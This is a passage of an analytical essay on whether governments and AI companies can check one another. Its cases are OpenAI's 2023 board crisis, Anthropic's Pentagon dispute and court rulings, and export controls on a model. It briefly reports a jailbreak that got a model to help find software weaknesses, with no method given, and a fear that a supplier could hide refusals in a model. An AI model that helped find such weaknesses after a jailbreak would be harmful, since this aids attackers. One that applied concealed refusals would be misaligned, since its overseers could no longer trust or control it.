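The same checks would help the well-meaning director whose tax data are wrong for seasonal workers. His caseworkers look at payslips, so they approve people whom the software refuses, and he learns of the fault from these disagreements even if he didn't suspect one.

If one party controls the council, the court and the auditor's office, all three approvers may belong to it. The director could then put his instruction into force the same evening, as he could before, and the auditor would ignore the difference in refusal rates. The 20 caseworkers would still see the refused families at appeals. If each had the 5 per cent chance of objecting assumed earlier, the chance that at least one objected would be 64 per cent.

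## Governments and AI companies as checks on each other

Checks inside a government can all fail if one party captures them. Some people hope that governments and AI companies, which have the most powerful AI, will restrain each other instead. A company might refuse to help a president spy on his critics, and a president might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But they could also make a deal, because companies want contracts and light regulation, and governments want the best AI.

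One body can restrain another only if it can inspect or block what the other does, or remove the people responsible. It may abuse its power if it answers to nobody, and it will probably not restrain a leader to whom it answers.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Investors in its for-profit arm had no vote on who ran the company, even though Microsoft alone had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also on the board. They said he had not been consistently candid with them.

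Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. The board agreed to reinstate him on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. A law firm later reviewed the affair and concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

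The board could legally remove Altman, but it could not make the removal last. It controlled OpenAI's computers and models, but the people who knew how to build the next model could leave. If 700 of them had left, OpenAI would have needed 35 weeks to replace them at 20 hires a week, while its rivals kept improving. The board also had little power to inspect the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

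Fisher worries about losing the employee who can resign in protest. At OpenAI, employees used this power against the board, the only body that could dismiss their chief executive. Many had a financial reason, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman more than directors who barely explained themselves. Staff can also restrain an executive. In 2026, their objections led OpenAI's president to drop a political donation. Their leverage helps whichever side they support, and they are not accountable to anyone outside the company.

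If AI agents had done most of OpenAI's work, the outcome would have depended on who controlled access to them, and the staff's opinion would have mattered little. If the board had held the passwords needed to instruct the agents, Altman could have left with every employee and the agents would have kept working under his replacement. But if he had held the passwords, he could have locked the directors out. The agents would have kept working for him while the directors sought a court order and someone to enforce it.

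### Who can dismiss the head of an AI company

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. At the time, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Despite its minority stake, the foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. However, nearly all the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

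The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated some of these conditions. This gives OpenAI's structure an indirect link to the public, because voters elect both officials.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the directors, and its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026. The trustees choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust is less secure against most investors acting together than against a single investor.

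Both structures have the formal power to remove a chief executive, but neither has had to use it against the wishes of almost the entire staff. Opposition on that scale forced OpenAI's board to reverse its removal of Sam Altman in 2023.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon started using specialised versions of Anthropic's Claude model in March 2025. The terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

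On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as too dangerous to buy from or as too important to do without.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off access to Claude the same day. The court's account contains little sign that anyone first asked whether a social-media post was a lawful order. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified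 networks, according to Ryan's *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026).

The government argued that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that it could not rely on a supplier that might interfere. It worried in particular that Anthropic could hide a refusal in a new version of Claude. An official also said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company during an operation if it needed an exception.

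Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She based her decision partly on the fact that once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see what users asked it, change it or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new version before using it. Of the six powers over an AI system, Anthropic had the power to train the model but almost no control over it afterwards.

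The government had also undermined its own claim that Anthropic was a threat. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. By April other agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California required the Pentagon to stop punishing Anthropic illegally, but did not require it to buy from the company.

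On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic in a parallel case about a supply chain risk label that Hegseth had imposed under another procurement law. The majority held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would add more restrictions to Claude because it already builds some in. The dissenting judge argued that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

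Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the label does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this in November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

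Anthropic could not inspect what the Pentagon did with Claude, and it had no power to remove anyone. It could refuse to sign, but that only made the Pentagon turn to another supplier. The courts had more power because they could demand the government's documents and block its orders, and a president cannot easily dismiss federal judges. But they were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI for mass surveillance.

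### Should a company be able to refuse its government?

Supporters of Anthropic's refusal can point to the lack of other restraints. If Congress has not decided how far the government may use AI to search Americans' records, almost any such search may count as lawful, so a supplier that declines to help gives people protection they would otherwise lack. Ryan nevertheless thinks it is dangerous to rely on private contracts for this protection, because they can change overnight. He notes that OpenAI said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but outsiders can't check how well its safeguards work because its work for the Pentagon is classified.

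Critics argue that Anthropic was exercising power without a mandate. Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives" who wanted a veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, makes the argument more calmly. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

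This objection would apply equally to a refusal that Anthropic's supporters disliked. Suppose a president wants to send an ally an AI system that shoots down missiles, Congress approves, and the supplier's chief executive refuses because he sympathises with the ally's enemy. The executive would be using the same power as Anthropic, and voters could not remove him. Musk's refusal to switch on satellite internet near Sevastopol raised a similar problem.

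The government has a better case than Anthropic on accountability. The president answers to Congress and the courts, and his party faces voters, while Anthropic's managers answer to a board and a trust. But this argument is weakest when the government wants AI for surveillance, because surveillance can help it escape those checks, and a leader who can identify every critic may never have to face a fair election.

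It therefore seems reasonable to let companies refuse, provided they state their limits before signing a contract and leave the government free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic mostly met these conditions. A company whose hidden refusal took effect during a battle would not meet them, and would deserve the label that the Pentagon gave Anthropic. Ryan proposes that independent reviewers with security clearance check whether the safeguards in classified contracts work, which would reduce the need for company vetoes. These reviewers could inspect what Anthropic could not, and they would answer to the public if the legislature appointed them.

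### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government can also stop a company from selling to other customers. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter placing Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic could no longer give foreign citizens access to either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it withdrew Fable 5 completely.

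The legal basis was export-control law, which was designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. It also exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, though companies can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. Anthropic had challenged the Pentagon on both administrative and constitutional grounds, so it had fewer ways to challenge the Commerce Department.

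The government apparently acted because Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made the model help find weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that these weaknesses were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is a good argument that the test did little harm, but a weaker argument that the safeguards worked, because the same jailbreak might have revealed something more serious.

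David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem and would lift the controls once it did. It is reasonable to demand that a company fix one jailbreak, but not that it guarantee nobody will ever find another, because no company knows how to do that. The government's critics suspected that it was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic, especially as it had not restricted rival models that could find the same weaknesses. Its motive is hard to establish from the outside. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the suspension was in effect temporary.

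In this case the state easily passed the most important part of the test by blocking a product with a single letter, although it seems to have relied on another company to inspect the product. But the officials who made the decision answered to the president and did not have to convince anyone independent first. A government that can act this quickly could stop a dangerous release before it did much damage. It could also threaten a company that refused to help with surveillance, and the company might give in without the public hearing about it.

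The suspension may also discourage companies from looking for faults. Two companies might sell models with the same weakness. One pays outsiders to look for faults and has to withdraw its model when they find the weakness, while the other does no testing and continues selling. The next year, neither has much reason to test. A rule requiring both to undergo the same tests would avoid this.

### The White House accord, the FTC and state laws

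On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models and to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that they also promised to hire an independent outside auditor and to have a board committee oversee the results. The accord does not set a common testing method or have the government appoint the auditors.

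*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. Each company will therefore hire and pay its own auditor, and nobody can use the accord to make the company act on the auditor's findings. The risks listed in the accord include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. These are important, but a company could get a perfect score on all of them while helping a government track its opponents.

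The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can force companies to hand over information. On 30 September, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC then sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also plans to question their top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

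FTC investigations of unfair or deceptive practices can lead to civil penalties (The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)). This might give the accord some legal force. If a company advertises that an outside auditor checks its models but never hires one, the FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers.

The FTC was designed to be independent of the president, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. The FTC may still investigate thoroughly. But when its members worry about their jobs, how much a company has to fear from the agency depends partly on whether the company is on good terms with the president or has angered him.

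State governments are less dependent on the president. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

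SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the state has to rely mostly on what companies and whistleblowers report. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires audits. An audit required by law is better than a voluntary one because a company can't cancel it when it expects bad results, though its value still depends largely on who chooses the auditor.

| Check | Power to inspect | Power to block or punish | Who enforces it | To whom the enforcer answers |
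|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | None | Nobody | Nobody |
| FTC inquiry | Demands for documents and testimony | Civil penalties | The FTC | Formally independent, but under pressure from the president |
| California's SB 53 | Published plans and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general | California's voters |

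The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If releasing a model a month early were worth $50 million, the company would gain even if it were certain to be fined. The law is more likely to work by creating evidence. If a company publishes a safety plan and ignores it, injured customers can use the plan in court, and journalists can compare it with the company's conduct.

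State attorneys general can also sue under older consumer-protection laws, as eight of them did against OpenAI in October. The federal government may try to stop states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their laws in court. He needs judges to strike those laws down or Congress to override them, so the states are one of the few checks on AI companies that a president can't remove by himself.

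### One willing supplier is enough

Competition between AI companies protects customers from high prices, but it makes refusal a much weaker restraint on government. An order that depends on 200 clerks can fail if a few refuse, whereas a contract that the government can offer to six companies goes ahead if just one accepts. Suppose each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing to build an illegal surveillance system. The chance that all six refuse is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, so the government has a 47 per cent chance of finding a supplier. If each company has only an even chance of refusing, the government's chance of finding a supplier rises to 98 per cent.

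Real companies also influence one another. If one publicly refuses the government's terms, others might be embarrassed into refusing too, or they might see it punished and accept out of fear. In February 2026, a rival agreed to supply the Pentagon on the same day the government punished Anthropic. If this becomes usual, companies will learn that refusing loses them a customer without protecting anybody.

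If Congress banned mass domestic surveillance with AI, the ban would bind every supplier, so the government could not get round it by changing companies. Someone would still have to enforce the law, but a court could punish both the official who placed the order and the company that accepted it.

Governments and companies also often fail to meet Persson and colleagues' two conditions for a working separation of powers: conflicting interests and a need for each other's agreement. A government with several possible suppliers does not need the agreement of any particular one. The two sides' interests also often match. For example, a president might protect a company from state regulation in return for a surveillance system, benefiting both at the expense of people who had no part in the deal.

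There is little evidence of an explicit bargain of this kind in the United States. The accord may simply reflect a belief that regulation would slow American companies down. The government has also investigated companies whose leaders signed the accord and severely punished one of them, so it has hardly merged with the industry. But other companies have seen how expensive a dispute with the government can be. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A less determined company, or one with less money for lawyers, might have accepted the Pentagon's terms in private.

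The public benefits when a government and a company disagree, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other wanted. The lawsuits over Claude put months of private negotiation on the record, including the uses that the Pentagon refused to rule out. When a company and a government agree, neither has a reason to sue, and outsiders may never see the terms.
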